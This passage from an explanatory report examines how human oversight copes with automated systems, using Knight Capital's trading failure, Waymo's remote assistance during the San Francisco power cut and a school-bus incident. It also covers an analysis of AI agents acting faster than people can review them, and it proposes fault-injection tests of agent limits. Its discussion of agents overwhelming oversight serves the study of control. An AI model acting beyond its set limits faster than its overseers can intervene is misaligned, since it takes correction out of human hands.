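Knight's staff could not make up for the missing connection. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers too. The market-wide halt was not triggered because the index barely moved.

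People at Knight nominally controlled trading by setting limits, but the firm depended on employees to notice a runaway program and understand it within minutes. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, in its first case under the rule, and required it to have an independent consultant review its controls. The case supports having software enforce limits on every order. It also shows that, because a cap that isn't connected to anything looks the same on paper as one that works, someone has to test the limits by sending orders they should reject.

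### How Waymo's remote staff help its cars

Stopping is usually safe for a single driverless car, but many cars stopping at once can block a city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, employs remote staff who answer the cars' questions but don't drive. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question to a shared pool of staff.
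2. Software assigns the question to someone with the right training. The car keeps control and goes on working on the problem, and in the vast majority of cases it finds the answer before the person replies.
3. Otherwise the person gives a fact or suggests a path, usually within seconds.
4. The car follows the advice or rejects it as unsafe, and the person returns to the pool.

Nobody watches any Waymo car continuously. The company's engineers and regulators set limits on where and when the cars may drive, and remote staff decide individual questions within those limits. This is the referral form of management by exception. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 people were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

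A person's quick answer can also be wrong and override a correct decision by the machine. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had its signals on. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport safety investigators, the agent, who was in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

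### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

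Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first lights failed around noon but caused the cars no notable trouble. Around 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In over 96% of all the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

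A fan-out calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car normally runs for 15 minutes between requests and each request takes 20 seconds. One person can then look after 46 cars. If dark traffic lights make each car send a request every two minutes, the fan-out falls to seven cars per person. The 829 cars would then need about 118 people, many more than the roughly 70 Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later.

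The city's account is harsher. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports that staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, including one that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. (The authority also reports over 1,500 stalled cars, but it probably counted stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.) So when hundreds of cars took the same precaution at once, they made the city less safe, even though the precaution made each crossing safer.

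Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in such requests, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. People then make one decision about the region instead of many about single junctions, which moves them from the action level towards the constraint level. But if a region is marked wrongly, every car there gets the same wrong information.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University thinks the power cut shows that regulators need rules for remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). One such rule could cover what a vehicle does when nobody answers. The driverless truck company Aurora (2026) told Markey that its trucks must stay safe without a reply, for example by pulling off the freeway. Pulling off is better than waiting at a junction, as long as there is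 room for every vehicle that does so.

Remote answers still don't solve every situation the fleet meets. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The same month, California banned the cars from its freeways because they kept entering closed construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and they may not use freeways anywhere in the country until it finds a better remedy. A ban like this works however fast the car acts and needs no remote staff. But people imposed it only after seeing the same failure several times, and it also stops freeway trips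 that would have gone well.

### AI agents that outpace review

Software agents can produce such surges without a power cut. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that a failure can spread through a group of agents faster than anyone can intervene. Agents working at machine speed overwhelm the escalation procedures that companies designed for human colleagues. Reid and colleagues conclude that oversight has to shift towards limits on what agents can do and controls that still work as the number of agents grows.

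They add that a company can run many copies of one agent, so a single flaw appears in all of them. If the retailer had fifty copies cleaning fifty regional databases, all fifty would probably misread the 1970 dates. Fifty engineers would be unlikely to make the same mistake, and one of them might warn the others. Scharre likewise defends human decisions about weapons because people err in different ways, which protects an army against thousands of identical errors. This argument is weaker when people have had the same training and see the same display, as the Patriot crews did.

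Reid and colleagues offer a framework but don't measure how often agents have outrun their supervisors. They talked to companies and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another in mid-2026. Most used agents for internal work that staff could review, or gave customer-facing agents very narrow tasks. For now, the power cut is better evidence of saturated oversight than anything known about office agents.

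Their most useful distinction is about who can impose a limit. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can stop them all. When several organisations share a platform, they can agree on common rules, much as traders accept an exchange's power to halt trading. On the open internet, no one governs all the agents, so a company can restrict or stop only its own. Two companies' purchasing agents could bid against each other all night, each within its own spending cap, and neither company could stop both.

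Unlike Patriot crews, many office agents can wait, so a company can slow them down until people can keep up. The company then loses some of the speed it bought the agents for, so it will want to know which actions need a person.

### Evidence on how far limits can go

Some of that evidence already exists in company records. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often people intervene. Waymo replied that it tracks the frequency of requests in detail but didn't give the figure, and Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Regulators would need the number of requests per hour, the average and longest waits, the share of answers that changed what the vehicle did, and how often those changes were right. With these figures for ordinary days and for emergencies, they could calculate how many people a fleet needs and whether the answers are worth waiting for.

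A company that uses office agents could run an experiment on a realistic copy of its systems. It would send a random half of the agents' referrals to a person and refuse the rest automatically. Comparing the two groups would show what the human answers add and what is lost by refusing. Engineers who had not written the limits would then introduce faults that hit all the agents at once, such as a wrong exchange rate or a half-finished software update like Knight's. The company would measure how much damage occurred before a limit stopped it, and how much occurred without breaking any limit.

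The number of different faults in such a test matters more than the number of agents, because running a thousand copies through the same fault shows only how they handle that fault. By a common statistical rule, a company that tests *n* independent faults and sees no serious damage can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. That means below about 10% after 30 faults and below about 1% after 300, but only for the kinds of faults the engineers thought to include.

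If the limits contained nearly all the damage and human answers did little to improve the outcome, people could stop deciding single cases and instead set limits, test them and decide when to restart after a halt. If serious damage often occurred within the limits, adding reviewers would not help while the agents ran at full speed, because nobody would see the harmful actions in time. The company would have to slow the agents down or deny them access to anything it could not restore.
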